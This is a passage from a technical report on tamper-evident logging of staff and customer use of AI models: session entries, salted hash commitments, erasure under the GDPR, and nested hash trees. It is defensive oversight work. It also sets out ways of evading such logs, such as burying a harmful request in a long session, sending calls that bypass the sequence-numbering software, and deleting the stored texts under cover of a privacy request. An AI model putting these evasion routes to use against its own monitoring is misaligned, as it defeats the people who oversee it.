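Internet providers had a similar problem in the 1990s. Their equipment used a protocol called RADIUS to report who had connected and for how long, mostly for billing. *RADIUS Accounting Interim Accounting Record Extension* (Calhoun and Beadles, 1998) explains that the protocol had one record for the start of a connection and one for the end, and proposes adding interim records. *RADIUS Extensions* (Rigney, Willats and Calhoun, 2000) includes such records.

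A log of model use could do the same, with an opening entry, an interim entry every T minutes and a closing entry. The opening entry would name the user, the model and the grant of access. Each interim entry would give the calls and tokens so far and fix the transcript up to that point with a hash. If a session lasts D minutes and D is a multiple of T, the closing entry takes the place of the last interim one:

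1 opening + (D/T − 1) interim + 1 closing = D/T + 1

A 24-hour session lasts 1,440 minutes, so the count depends on T as follows:

- T = 10: 1 + 143 + 1 = 145 entries
- T = 60: 1 + 23 + 1 = 25 entries

Logging every call the day-long agent makes would take about 5,000 entries. With one entry every 10 minutes (T = 10), the agent could make about 35 calls between entries, and with one every 60 minutes (T = 60), about 212. The operator would have the same 10 or 60 minutes to alter the latest part of the transcript.

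Interim entries also let a monitor detect when logging stops. Once a session is open, the next entry is due at a known time. If it doesn't arrive, either the software has crashed or somebody has cut off the logging, and the monitor can find out which while the people involved are still at work. A missing certificate can't be detected this way, because nobody knows when the next one should appear.

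For RADIUS, the minimum interval between updates was 60 seconds and the recommended minimum was 600, according to a rule quoted in *What are the consequences of a low Acct-Interim-Interval?* (DeKok, 2019). DeKok adds that most equipment does not allow intervals below 300 seconds and that shorter ones have little benefit. The limit keeps traffic down, since the number of updates per second equals the number of open sessions divided by the interval in seconds. *Acct-Delay-Time missing with RADIUS accounting*, an exchange among developers, gives the example of 10,000 connected users, who generate about 30 updates a second at five-minute intervals and 500 a second at 20-second intervals.

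In the staff-access case, the added volume is small. If the average session lasts 30 minutes, T = 10 produces four entries per session, or 146 million a year. T = 60 produces two, or 73 million, because the sessions end before the first interim entry is due. Both totals are far below the 1.8 billion entries produced by logging each call separately.

Logging by session still produces far fewer entries than logging every call when staff run agents around the clock. In the most extreme case from the previous section, each of the 5,000 insiders keeps 100 agents running all day. If each agent counts as one open session, there are 500,000 open sessions, and the operator would write about 833 interim entries a second at T = 10 and 139 at T = 60, compared with 28,900 a second at one entry per call.

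For the whole service, writing just an opening and a closing entry for each of the 91 billion sessions a year would produce about 182 billion entries. If the operator also wrote interim entries for every chat left open in a browser tab, most of the log would record inactivity. To avoid this, the server could close a chat after, say, 30 minutes without a call and open a new session, linked to the old one, if the user came back.

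Batches fit the scheme more easily. The customer submits all the prompts at the start, so the opening entry can include a hash of the complete input. The closing entry follows within about 24 hours and includes the results and the counts.

### Hiding misuse inside a session

An insider who knows that the log has one entry per session can hide a harmful request in a long, routine session. Suppose the session has 500 calls, and 499 of them are about fixing bugs. The entry shows a bug-fixing session of normal length. An auditor who reads ten calls at random has a 2% chance of finding the harmful one. The auditor could read all 500, but if each call adds 2,000 tokens of new text, that is a million tokens, or about 750,000 words.

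Per-call entries help identify a bad request only if something other than its text is unusual, such as being sent at 3 a.m. or producing a very long answer. To find it by its content, the company would have to automatically screen the full text of every call. The log could then show that the screened text was the text the model had received.

The insider could also never close the session, which would keep it out of a log that had only closing entries. Opening and interim entries remove most of this advantage, because everybody can see that a session has been running for 19 days. A maximum session length removes the rest. The server could close every session after 24 hours and start a new one that links back to it, so an agent that works for a week would produce seven linked sessions. The limit also helps with sessions that run past the date on which the operator starts a new log. It has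 to apply to everybody, because an exemption for important projects would soon cover the projects that most needed watching.

A careful insider might spread a harmful project over hundreds of short sessions, each with one innocent-looking question. Limiting session length doesn't prevent this, and logging each call separately doesn't make the pattern obvious either. Records of access grants are more useful, because a reviewer can collect all the sessions one person ran under one stated purpose and check whether they make sense together.

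All these checks assume that the calls reached the log. *Verifiable AI Provenance Framework (VAP)* (Kamimura, 2026), an expired proposal for an internet standard, adds sequence numbers to the hash tree so that a missing entry leaves a visible gap, such as a session whose numbers skip from 30 to 32. But a request sent straight to the model, bypassing the software that assigns the numbers, leaves no gap.

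The remaining check is to compare the log with an independent measure of use. *RADIUS Accounting* (Rigney, 2000) lists fields for the length of a connection and the amount of data sent in each direction, which a provider could compare with its other measurements. The closing entry for a model session could similarly give total calls and tokens. The provider could then add up a day's closing entries, plus the running totals of sessions still open, and compare the total with billing records or the computing time used.

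The comparison takes some care. Batch requests cost half as much, so a total in dollars has to count them separately. Companies may not bill their own staff, which leaves only the meters on the computers to compare against. Tokens also differ in how much computing they take. When an agent resends its history with every call, the servers can often reuse earlier work from a cache, and OpenTelemetry has separate fields for these cached input tokens. In the 50-call bug-fixing session, up to 96% of the 2.55 million tokens could be repeats. An auditor who ignored this would expect far more computing time than the session used, and an insider could use the difference for unlogged calls.

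Even a good comparison can miss some calls. The 5,000 insiders make 5 million calls a day, so if the meters are accurate to within 1%, about 50,000 average calls could go missing unnoticed, enough for 1,000 complete agent sessions. Checking each model separately would shrink this margin where it matters most. If only 50 people had access to an unreleased model and used it at the same rate, 1% would be 500 calls a day, or ten sessions. The check works best when the people who run the meters don't report to the people who run the log, for example because the company rents its computers from an outside provider that keeps its own records.

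## What an entry contains: hashing prompts and outputs

A log entry has to tie a company to a particular prompt and answer without showing their text to people who read the log. A hash does this in 32 bytes, however long the text is, so every entry can be the same size.

The entry below takes 200 bytes, and all later calculations use that figure. It describes one model call. An entry for a session would have the same fields, with totals as its counts and with commitments to the transcript so far. (A commitment here is a hash of a text together with a secret random value called a salt.)

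| Field | Bytes |
|---|---|
| Commitment to the request | 32 |
| Commitment to the response | 32 |
| Hash of the model version and system prompt | 32 |
| Hash of the session's previous entry | 32 |
| Account pseudonym | 32 |
| Record number | 8 |
| Time | 8 |
| Token counts (new input, cached input, output) | 12 |
| Number of calls | 4 |
| Purpose code, which points to a grant of access | 4 |
| Format version and entry type | 4 |
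| **Total** | **200** |

The prompts, answers and salts stay in a separate store that fewer people can open.

The response should include everything the model produced, even reasoning hidden from the user. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) leaves reasoning out of its log of agent actions, partly because the form of reasoning varies between models and because providers may forbid customers to record it. Neither reason applies to an AI company that logs its own models. An insider with direct access may also be able to read the reasoning.

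The system prompt is the standing instructions that the company puts before a conversation. Its hash and the model version together identify a setup, so a monitor can count the calls to each setup and notice a new one, such as a model running without its usual safety instructions. Anything that changes from call to call, like the date or the user's name, should go in the request so that the hash stays the same. The company should record the model version as a hash of the model's weights, as Forethought recommends, because staff could attach an old version name to different weights.

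Including the hash of the previous entry in each new one records the order of a session's calls. If two calls follow the same entry, the conversation forked there. A helper agent's first entry has no previous entry in its own session, so it can instead include the hash of the entry from which another agent started it.

Existing designs use more space. Ojewale and colleagues write each entry as a line of text with a free-form details field, and include both its own hash and the previous entry's. Text is easy to read but takes more space, since a 32-byte hash becomes 64 characters. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured 272 bytes per event for a plain text log and 512 for their full system. Their events also record details the sample entry omits, such as which safety rule checked an action and who approved it. At 200 bytes per entry, a year of calls in the staff-access case would fit on a laptop.

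### Guessing a prompt from its hash

An outsider can't reverse a hash, but anyone can hash a guess and see whether it matches. This is enough to recover a text that is short or follows a template. Suppose a personnel department uses a tool that always sends the model the same sentence, "Summarise the sick-leave record of ___ for a dismissal hearing", with a name in the gap. An outsider who has the log and knows the template tries a list of ten million names:

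- 10 million names × 1 hash each = 10 million hashes
- 10 million hashes ÷ 1 million a second = 10 seconds

A million hashes a second is slow for a modern laptop. The outsider can also save the hashes, which take up 320 MB, and use them to look up every other entry in the log without recomputing them. Short answers are even easier to guess. If the model only ever replies "approve" or "refuse", two guesses are enough. OpenWallet Foundation Labs' *Selective Disclosure Mechanics* gives the example of a hashed age between 18 and 100, which takes at most 83 guesses.

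Plain hashes also show when two people sent the same prompt, even if nobody can guess what it was.

A salted commitment prevents both problems. The company generates a random salt for each text and hashes the two together:

commitment = SHA-256(salt, text)

With a 16-byte salt, the outsider has to guess the name and the salt together, and there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) possible salts. Trying them all for a single name would take about 10¹⁹ years at a trillion guesses a second. The company still can't pass off a different text as the one it logged, because nobody knows how to find a different text and salt with the same hash.

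The request and the response need separate salts. Otherwise, an auditor who received the salt to check a prompt could also use it to test guesses at the response. *RFC 9901*, a standard for digital documents such as identity cards, salts each field separately so that a person can reveal a birth date but not an address. An operator could likewise salt the parts of a long request separately. *Mandato* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do, commits only to the sensitive values in an agent's action and leaves the rest readable.

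### Storing salts or deriving them from a key

The company has to keep the salts, because without them it cannot show that a text matches its entry. Two 16-byte salts per entry add 32 bytes to the private store. That comes to 58 GB a year in the staff-access case and 29 TB in the whole-service case at one entry per call.

The company could save this space by computing each salt from the record number and one secret key, and storing only the key. But deleting a single salt would then achieve nothing, since anyone with the key could compute it again. To erase one record, the company would have to compute and store the salts of all the records it wanted to keep, then destroy the key.

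The keys that Bindschaedler and colleagues use to encrypt stored texts have this problem. They compute each event's key from the key for its epoch, which is a batch of events, and warn that erasure requires destroying or replacing the epoch's key. But they compute the epoch's key from a master secret, so anyone who holds that secret can recompute it.

A compromise is to generate an independent random key for each account each month. The table assumes 5,000 staff and 700 million users across the whole service.

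| | Random salt for every text | One key for the log | One key per account per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff access, per year | 58 GB | 32 bytes | 1.9 MB |
| Whole service, per year | 29 TB | 32 bytes | 269 GB |
| To erase one record | delete two salts | store every other salt, destroy the key | store that account's other salts for the month, destroy its key |
| To erase an account's month | delete its salts | store everyone else's salts, destroy the key | destroy one key |

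An insider in the staff-access case makes about 30,000 calls a month, so erasing one of them under the monthly scheme means storing just under 1 MB of salts for the others. Random salts are the simpler choice for staff logs, though, because 58 GB is so little to store. Monthly keys make more sense for a consumer service.

With either kind of derived salt, an auditor should receive the individual salts and never the key. Bindschaedler and colleagues make the same point about their own scheme. An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand should be able to read only those three, but a court that obtained the epoch's key could read all thousand.

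### Deciding exactly which bytes to hash

Two programs have to turn the same request into exactly the same bytes, or their hashes won't match. Text that looks the same on screen can be stored as different bytes. The word "café" takes four bytes in an old European character encoding and five in UTF-8, the usual one today. It takes six in UTF-8 if the software stores the accent as a separate character.

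Most model APIs exchange data as JSON, a text format made up of named fields. JSON allows fields in any order, extra spaces and several ways of writing a number. These two requests mean the same thing but have different hashes:

```
{"temperature": 1.0, "model": "m1"}
{"model":"m1","temperature":1}
```

Guan (2026), in *AEX*, deals with these details in an add-on for existing model APIs. The provider returns a signed statement with each answer, which ties the answer to the request. To produce the hash of the request, the software takes five steps:

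1. It removes the field for the signed statement, because a statement cannot contain its own hash.
2. It selects the fields to cover. The client can choose the whole request, everything except certain fields, or only certain fields.
3. It adds a nonce, a random number from the client that works like a salt. This step is optional.
4. It rewrites the result in a standard form, with sorted fields, no extra spaces and one way of writing each number. Both requests above become the second one.
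5. It puts a label in front, "AEX-REQ-V1" for requests, and computes the SHA-256 hash. Responses have a different label, so nobody can pass off the hash of one as the hash of the other.

Bindschaedler and colleagues use a compact binary format called deterministic CBOR for the same purpose. They say it solves the problem of different spellings of accented characters, but neither CBOR nor AEX's standard form converts one spelling of "é" into the other. The log should therefore cover the characters exactly as the server received them, and the store should keep them unchanged. The salt also needs a fixed length, because otherwise somebody might later claim that its last byte was the first byte of the prompt.

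When a client asks AEX to cover only certain fields, AEX also records which of them are missing from the request. Suppose a client asks it to cover the "tools" field but sends a request without one. If software on the way to the model then adds a web search tool, the hash no longer matches. A log for catching insiders should cover the whole request, because an insider could hide an instruction in any field it left out.

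AEX's nonce protects less than a secret salt because Guan's sample response includes it in the signed statement, next to the hash of the request. Someone who obtained the statement could still try ten million names, although a table computed in advance would be useless. The formula for a complete response has no nonce. A log's salts have to be kept out of its entries.

**Attachments.** AEX covers only JSON and leaves audio and other binary data for later work. A request often contains only a link to an uploaded file, and a hash of the link would still match if somebody replaced the file. The request therefore needs a hash of each file's contents, with a separate salt if an auditor might see the prompt but not the file. The same applies to web pages and documents that an agent retrieves. Bindschaedler and colleagues include hashes of these sources in each event so that an investigator can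 trace a harmful action back to a document with hidden instructions.

**Streamed answers.** Servers usually send an answer in small pieces as the model writes it. AEX hashes each piece with its position, and then adds it to a running hash that starts from the request:

pieceᵢ = SHA-256(label, i, text of piece i)

runningᵢ = SHA-256(runningᵢ₋₁, pieceᵢ)

If a piece is missing, changed or out of order, the final hash is different. The provider can also sign the running hash partway through, so a user who loses the connection can still prove what arrived. However, the same answer split into different pieces has a different final hash, so an investigator would need to know where every piece began and ended to recompute it. A company that logs its own output can avoid this by feeding the plain text into SHA-256 as the model produces it. The function processes its input in order and can give a result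 at any point, so if somebody stops the model early, the entry can still cover the text that the user saw.

A company's software may change a request before it reaches the model by filling in default settings, adding instructions or shortening the history. Filters may also remove part of the answer before the user sees it. An entry that covered only what the user typed would miss an instruction that a colleague slipped in later, while one that covered only what the model received would make it look as if the user had written that instruction.

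AEX allows one hash for the request as the user sent it and another for the request as the model received it. Each program that changes the request signs a receipt with the hashes before and after. The programs must all use the same nonce and selection of fields, so none can quietly drop a field from the record. Changes to the answer have similar receipts. The sample entry has room for only one commitment to the request, but the committed text can include both versions and all the receipts, and the commitment is still 32 bytes. As Guan points out, a receipt does not show that a change was reasonable, and a signed statement does not rule out a hidden prompt.

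### Hashing a conversation that keeps growing

Because agents resend their history with every call, hashing each request in full means hashing the same text again and again. Take an agent that runs for 500 turns and adds 2,000 tokens in each:

- Full history every time: 2,000 × (500 × 501 ÷ 2) = 250.5 million tokens
- New text only: 2,000 × 500 = 1 million tokens

At about four bytes per token, that is 1 GB compared with 4 MB. A modern processor can hash a gigabyte in a few seconds, so the computing time is manageable. Storage is a bigger problem, because a company that kept a separate copy of each full request would use 250 times as much space for the same conversation.

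The sample entry already allows the method that takes less computation. Each entry commits to the new text and, by including the hash of the previous entry, to everything before it. To check the full context of the 500th call, an investigator has to collect all 500 parts. But the investigator can also check each part alone, so losing the text of turn 37 doesn't prevent checking the others.

This shortcut is safe only if the old part of the request is unchanged. A customer's software controls what it resends and could rewrite turn 3 to contain a forbidden instruction, which the log would never cover if the operator hashed only the latest message. The server therefore has to compare the resent history with what it received before, which it must do anyway to reuse cached work. If the two match, it hashes only the new text. Otherwise, it hashes the whole request. The same rule covers agents that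 replace their history with a summary. If a badly designed agent put the current time at the top of every request, the history would never match, and the server would have to hash all 250 million tokens.

### Lost texts and reruns

A hash can only verify a text that someone has kept, because the text can't be recovered from the hash. If the company loses a prompt, the entry still shows when it arrived and how long it was. Bindschaedler and colleagues list this among the limits of their system and recommend keeping a copy of the texts on another machine. An insider who can't alter the log may still be able to delete the stored texts.

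Running the model again can't replace keeping the answer, because the new answer may be different. Models often choose their words partly at random, and the answer can change even when the random numbers are fixed. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the chips that run large models produce slightly different rounding errors each time. If one of these errors changes a single token, everything after it can change too. The new answer may be a good response to the same prompt and still have a different hash.

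Guo and colleagues avoid this problem by recording more. At each step, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a score and chooses the next token from those with the highest scores. The server saves these scores, or just the list of top-ranked tokens, and gives the user a hash of them. In an audit, the server reruns the model in high precision and makes the model choose the same tokens as before, so that a small error can't lead to a different output. It then measures how far the new scores are from the saved ones.

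They tested this on Llama 3 70B, an open model, using a distance from 0 to 1. The distance exceeded 0.1 at 0.017% of steps when the server ran the model as promised, 1.7% when it saved money by using less precise arithmetic, and 11% when it substituted a much smaller model.

This requires about 1 KB of data per token, by their estimate for the largest open models. One token therefore takes up as much space as five complete log entries. Applied to the workloads in this report's earlier examples, the estimate gives:

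| Workload | Tokens a day | Data for reruns, per day |
|---|---|---|
| Staff access, counting each piece of text once | 10 billion | 10 TB |
| Staff access, counting resent history every time | 255 billion | 255 TB |
| Whole service, at 1,000 tokens per call | 2.5 trillion | 2.5 PB |
| Google's APIs in October 2026 | 46 trillion | 46 PB |

The lower staff figure is possible if the server reuses cached work and saves the data only once. Guo and colleagues suggest deleting the data after a fixed time if nobody asks for an audit. Keeping it for 30 days would take 300 TB for staff access, which an AI company could easily afford, and 75 PB for the whole service.

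Saving the data slowed their servers by 1% or less, but producing a proof took 400 to 900 times as long as the original answer. They limit the total computation by testing only a small sample of requests. About 3,000 tests are enough to catch a provider that cheats on a tenth of its requests, with 95% probability, even if testing a cheated request reveals the cheating only 1% of the time. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) reduces the time for a proof from minutes to milliseconds by checking a few random paths through the model's calculations. Each check gives weaker assurance, so the method relies on repeated checks.

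Both methods suit customers who suspect a provider of cutting costs. But an insider might misuse a model only once, and a random sample of 3,000 from the staff's 5 million daily calls has a 0.06% chance of including that call. A rerun could expose an insider who logged an invented prompt with a real answer, but not one who also ran a harmless query and logged only that query.

### What the readable fields give away

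Even if the log stores only a commitment to each text, someone who can read the entries learns a lot from the times, counts and pseudonyms. Suppose an employee shares a screenshot of a chat that shows the time to the second. About 58 calls happen each second in the staff-access case, and the length of the conversation would probably identify the right one. The reader can then use its pseudonym to find all the employee's other entries, which show when she works, when she was on holiday and which nights she stayed up late.

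A token count can also identify a document. If a leaked report is 48,213 tokens long, an entry with slightly more input tokens points to the person who gave the report to the model.

If the pseudonym is a plain hash of an email address, someone can identify the person by hashing every insider's address and comparing the results, which takes at most 5,000 tries at a company with 5,000 insiders. The pseudonym should be generated with a secret key and change every month, so that one screenshot exposes only a month of a person's activity. The company can keep a private table that links each person's pseudonyms for its own reviewers.

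Rounding also helps. If the operator rounded each call's input token count to the nearest 1,000 and put the exact count under the commitment, the rounding errors would mostly cancel out. Over 5 million calls, the total would typically be off by about 650,000 tokens out of 250 billion, which is far too small to affect a comparison with computing time.

The example in *RFC 9901* includes fake hashes to hide how many real fields a document has. Fake log entries could similarly hide a night of low use, but auditors would need a way to tell which entries were fake, and an insider could claim that entries with no matching text were fake. It is safer to limit who can read the entries and give everyone else only the tree heads.

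### Hashes as personal data, and how to erase them

The GDPR, the EU's main privacy law, often lets people have their personal data erased, but a transparency log is meant to keep every entry. The closest official guidance comes from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of Europe's privacy regulators. It covers blockchains, which make erasure difficult because they are also meant to keep every entry. Many parties usually run a blockchain together, though, and parts of the guidance do not apply to a chain that one organisation runs for itself.

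According to the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026), a hash of personal data is still personal data, even with a salt. An unsalted hash generally does not protect the data well enough for a public blockchain. But if the salt is deleted without ever having leaked, and the hash function remains secure, nobody should be able to link the hash to the original text.

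The guidelines are less clear about whether to put hashes on a blockchain at all. One passage recommends keyed hashes and commitments where a record is necessary, and another advises against storing hashed personal data on a blockchain. During the public consultation, some respondents asked for certain cryptographic methods to count as fully compliant, or for transaction identifiers not to count as personal data. The EDPB (2026) rejected both requests. A company therefore can't assume that salting its hashes makes it compliant, and it has to treat its pseudonyms as personal data too.

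The position may differ for an outside auditor. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the EU's highest court, the CJEU, considered a banking authority that had collected comments from a failed bank's shareholders and creditors and passed some of them, without names, to the consultancy Deloitte. The court held that such data is not always personal data for the recipient, because the recipient may have no way to identify the people. The authority still had to tell people about the transfer, since it could identify them itself. By the same reasoning, an AI company would have to tell its staff and users that auditors receive log entries, even if the auditors couldn't identify them.

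To erase a record, the company deletes the prompt, the answer and both salts, including copies in backups or with auditors. The entry stays in the log and every inclusion and consistency proof still works. Its two commitments are now 64 bytes of meaningless data, but the time, counts and pseudonym remain readable. The EDPB applies retention periods to identifiers as well as content, and wants to prevent anyone from linking a person's old records to new ones. If the company derives the pseudonym from the account's monthly key, destroying that key removes both the salts and the pseudonym's link to the account. The company also has to delete the corresponding line in its private table.

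An insider who can't change an entry could also destroy evidence by deleting the text and salts behind it and calling this a privacy request. *MemLineage* (2026), a system that protects the memory of AI agents, records each deletion as a new signed entry with the reason and the original entry's ID. A log of model use could do the same in another 200 bytes and require a second person to approve each deletion. An investigator who found text missing could then see who had ordered the deletion. If there were no such entry, that would be a reason to investigate further.

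## Putting many queries under one entry with nested hash trees

Logging by session keeps the main log small, but if an entry covers the transcript with a single hash, an auditor needs the whole transcript to check one call. The operator can avoid this by building a separate hash tree for each session, with one record per call, and putting only that tree's top hash in the main log. In the staff-access case, the main log then gains 36.5 million entries a year, or a few times that with interim entries, instead of one for each of the 1.8 billion calls. An auditor can still verify any single call.

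Each call still has its own 200-byte record, in the format from the previous section, but the company stores it privately with the prompts. The entry in the main log contains only the session's top hash and totals, so the log's readers learn less about individual staff. If sessions last 30 minutes, about 2,000 are open at any moment, so a screenshot that shows the time of a message no longer identifies one entry unless it also shows when the session began.

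Some existing designs treat a session as one item. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes software that packs the record of a whole agent run into a signed file and adds it to an append-only tree. *Verifiable ACRs* (2026), a draft from the internet standards body IETF, defines a common format for signed records of whole conversations. By contrast, *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) sketches a ledger with one leaf for each inference, meaning one request and its answer.

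### Checking one call through both levels

We can show how nesting works with the toy hash from the first section, where the hash of two numbers is the last two digits of 3 × left + 7 × right. Suppose the log has three sessions, A, B and C, with four, four and two calls. Each session's entry contains its top hash and other fields, such as the account and the time, which we represent with a single two-digit number.

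```
                              A               B               C
top hash of the log                               25
                                      90
hash of the entry             41              81              65
other fields                  17              35              54
top hash of the session       70              68              29
                           85    45        95    69
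calls                    21 46  73 18    32 57  64 11       40  87
```

An auditor has the record of the third call in session B and wants to check it against the signed top hash, 25. The operator supplies the session's entry, the hashes 11 and 95 from inside the session, and the hashes 41 and 65 from the main log. The auditor hashes the record and gets 64.

1. 64 and 11 give 192 + 77 = 269, so 69.
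2. 95 and 69 give 285 + 483 = 768, so 68, which is the session's top hash in the entry.
3. 35 and 68 give 105 + 476 = 581, so 81, the hash of the entry.
4. 41 and 81 give 123 + 567 = 690, so 90.
5. 90 and 65 give 270 + 455 = 725, so 25.

The result matches, and the auditor has seen no other call. The two proofs together are about as long as one proof in a log of every call.

Consistency proofs also work inside a session. If each interim entry contains the session's top hash so far, the operator can show that the 3 p.m. tree is the 2 p.m. tree with only new calls appended.

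Software that uses several kinds of tree has to keep their rules separate. *NovaFabric* (2026), a later paper on the same agent recorder, lists three tree designs in the program and notes that mixing their rules produces a wrong top hash with no error message. Labels like those in AEX prevent this if call records, session trees and main-log entries each have their own label.

### A chain or a tree inside the session

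The inner structure could also be a hash chain. For each call, the operator hashes the record and then combines the result with the previous link:

linkᵢ = SHA-256(linkᵢ₋₁, hash of record i)

The last link depends on every record in the session, so it can go in the main log in place of a top hash. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) proposes a similar chain for agents that run experiments. The server signs an opening record before the session starts and the last link when the session closes.

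Adding a call costs about the same either way. Over a session of n calls, a chain takes 2n hashes and a tree takes 2n − 1, although a tree needs a few more whenever the operator wants a top hash partway through. The difference is in proving that one call belongs to the session. To check the first call in a chain, an auditor needs the hash of every later record:

| Session or batch | Proof for the first call, chain | Proof for the first call, tree |
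|---|---|---|
| 50 calls | 49 hashes, 1.6 KB | 6 hashes, 192 bytes |
| 5,000 calls | 4,999 hashes, 160 KB | 13 hashes, 416 bytes |
| 50,000 requests | 49,999 hashes, 1.6 MB | 16 hashes, 512 bytes |

A chain is usable for a 50-call session, but a tree is better for a batch job, and the difference grows with the number of calls. *Right to History* cites an early tree-based log by Crosby and Wallach in which a proof for 80 million events took 3 KB. The same proof could take 2.6 GB with a chain.

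Chains also force the operator to write records one at a time. *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026), a draft standard for logging agents' actions, points out that software cannot produce the next record in a chain until it has finished and signed the current one. If 20 helper agents shared a chain, they would have to take turns writing records. With a tree, the operator can hash their records in parallel and decide the order afterwards.

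A plain chain can't represent a forked conversation, because its last link covers only one branch. The proposal for conferences handles sub-agents by keeping all agents' actions in one chain, where each entry names the agent that acted and a "spawn" entry records the creation of a new one. A tree over all the calls, in order of arrival, needs no special rule, because each 200-byte record already includes the hash of the call it followed. In the earlier example of a user who edits the fourth of ten messages and then sends two more, the tree has 13 leaves, and the records of the original and edited messages both include the hash of the third call.

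### VCT: chains, conversations and accounts

The most detailed nested design for chatbots comes from Xing, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VCT*, short for Verifiable Conversation Transcript. They want courts and auditors to be able to trust a chat record even if the user or the company might have altered it. VCT has three layers:

- Each question and its answer form a pair. The system hashes the pair together with the model settings, any file details, the time and the hash of the pair before it. If the user edits a question or asks for a new answer, a new chain branches off at that point.
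- A hash tree over the last hash of each branch gives a top hash for the conversation.
- A hash tree over the conversations' top hashes gives a top hash for the account.

After each new pair, the server recomputes the account's top hash, signs it, and sends it to the user's device with a proof. The device stores only the previous top hash and its signatures. It checks that the new top hash follows from the old one and adds the user's signature, after which neither side can plausibly deny the record.

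In a log of staff use, the user's signature would help tie a session to a person. However, the device signs after it has received the answer, so an insider could read the answer and refuse to sign. VCT also records nothing when the server fails to return an answer. A company that wanted to catch misuse would have to log the call first and treat the signature as extra evidence. Xing and colleagues' security analysis does not cover collusion, and an executive who controlled both the server's key and a user's key could sign any history.

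VCT also lets a user's phone and laptop compare their signed top hashes to detect whether the server has shown them different histories. If the hashes differ after both devices have synchronised, the two signed versions are supposed to prove misconduct to an outsider. As written, though, the outsider checks only that both signatures are valid and the top hashes differ. Because the top hash changes with every message, a user could falsely accuse an honest server by presenting yesterday's version and today's. The server would have to respond with the signed steps between them, much as a log operator would with a consistency proof.

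**Deletion.** When a user deletes a conversation, VCT keeps its place in the account's tree but replaces its top hash with a marker:

marker = Hash("DEL_SESSION", old top hash, time of deletion)

The server can then remove the text. The marker shows that a conversation existed and when the user deleted it. Anyone who kept a copy of the text can still match that copy to the old top hash. To avoid conflicts, the server accepts a deletion only from a device that has the latest version of the account, and other devices must apply the deletion before they can add anything.

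Because the old hash remains after a chat is deleted, someone could still test guesses about a short chat against it unless the hash also covered something secret. VCT's model settings include a random number that could serve as a salt if the company kept it secret and deleted it with the text. The settings used in the prototype's tests don't include this number.

**Timings.** Xing and colleagues ran the prototype, a Python program, on a laptop-class processor. Each figure is the average of 50 runs and excludes model, network and disk time.

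| Account | Adding, branching or deleting | Merging changes from several devices | Comparing two devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost empty | about 0.3 ms | about 0.3 ms | about 0.3 ms |
| 20 conversations, very short text | 1.7–1.8 ms | 4.4 ms | 0.3 ms |
| 20 conversations, realistic text | 8.5–9.1 ms | 58.3 ms | 0.3 ms |
| 100 conversations, very short text | 6.8–7.4 ms | 18.5 ms | 0.3 ms |

None of these delays would bother someone waiting for a chatbot. The times grow with the account because the prototype recomputes far more of it than the update requires. An insider who starts 20 sessions a day would pass 100 sessions in the first week and reach 7,300 in a year, when the prototype might take half a second per call. Production software would have to recompute only the path from the changed conversation to the top.

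**Storage.** The hashes, signatures and related data add roughly 200 bytes per pair, however long the text is. In the test with realistic text, each pair had about 21 KB: a 4 KB question, a 16 KB answer and half a kilobyte of file details. The overhead was 20,896 bytes on top of 2.30 MB of text, or 0.9%. With placeholder text of 41 bytes per pair, it was the same 20,896 bytes, about three times the size of the text. For the 1,000-token calls assumed earlier for the whole service, it would be about 5%.

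### Whether private conversations belong in a public log

Xing and colleagues reject the Certificate Transparency model for conversations for three reasons. Unlike certificates, chats are private, so it is impractical to ask all users to audit one public log. An append-only log never changes an old entry, but in VCT a branch's hash changes with every new message. Conflicting histories in a certificate log are a sign of cheating, but a chat may branch because the user edited a question.

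Publishing only top hashes deals with the second and third reasons fairly easily. Each new version of an account or session can be a new entry, so no old entry has to change, and a deletion is another version. Branches stay inside the version that contains them. A conflict between two tree heads of the main log would still prove cheating.

A salted top hash keeps the text private, but an entry for every message would still show when each account was active. The operator could instead gather the latest top hashes of all accounts into one tree every minute and publish only that tree's top hash. That would be 525,600 entries a year, whether the service had 5,000 users or 700 million. Each account would need a fixed place in the tree, because otherwise the operator could include two versions of the same account and show one to the user's phone and the other to their laptop.

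Xing and colleagues' argument is sound against a public log of conversations, but weak against a public log of hashes. They don't seem to object to publishing hashes, since their own design has the account's top hash and both signatures "publicly anchored", though they don't explain where. But public monitors can't tell from hashes that a session is missing, so somebody else has to notice. Users of a consumer service can check their own accounts, but in a log of staff use, the person best able to notice a missing session may be the one who wanted it removed.

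### Agent Flight Recorder: a tree for every 100 events

Bindschaedler and colleagues group events by number instead of by session. Their recorder writes one event for each action an agent takes. Besides the approvals and sources mentioned earlier, an event covers what the agent intended, what ran and what changed. Each event includes the hash of the one before. After each epoch of 100 events, the recorder builds a hash tree over them and links its top hash to the previous epoch:

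epoch hash = Hash(top hash of this epoch's tree, previous epoch hash)

Only each epoch's hash and a pointer to the previous epoch's hash go on a public blockchain. The events stay with the operator. If the operator later drops a whole epoch, the next epoch's pointer no longer matches the hash before it. But leaving out a single event before the recorder sees it keeps the chain intact.

In tests of a Python prototype with up to 10,000 simulated events, the full system took a median of 48 microseconds per event, nearly all of it for the hash chain. The slowest 1% took around 30 milliseconds because the program had to build the tree and sign a blockchain transaction at the end of each epoch. On 38 events from real coding agents, the overhead was smaller.

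To test the protection, they edited, deleted and swapped events at ten positions in a 10,000-event log. A chain alone caught all the swaps but missed an edit or deletion of the very last event, because no event follows it. Adding the trees caught those as well. Neither the chain nor the trees caught a forked history, because each version was internally consistent. Comparing the forks with the published hashes exposed all ten. An intruder who controlled the machine could rebuild both the chain and the trees, so detecting that tampering depends on the copy of the hashes kept outside the machine.

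At the assumed prices, publishing the hashes for 100,000 events would cost about $2.30 on a low-cost network built on top of Ethereum and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. In the staff-access case, one epoch per 100 calls would cost $115 a day on the cheaper network and create a new epoch more than once every two seconds. One epoch a minute would be enough for most purposes and cost about $3 a day.

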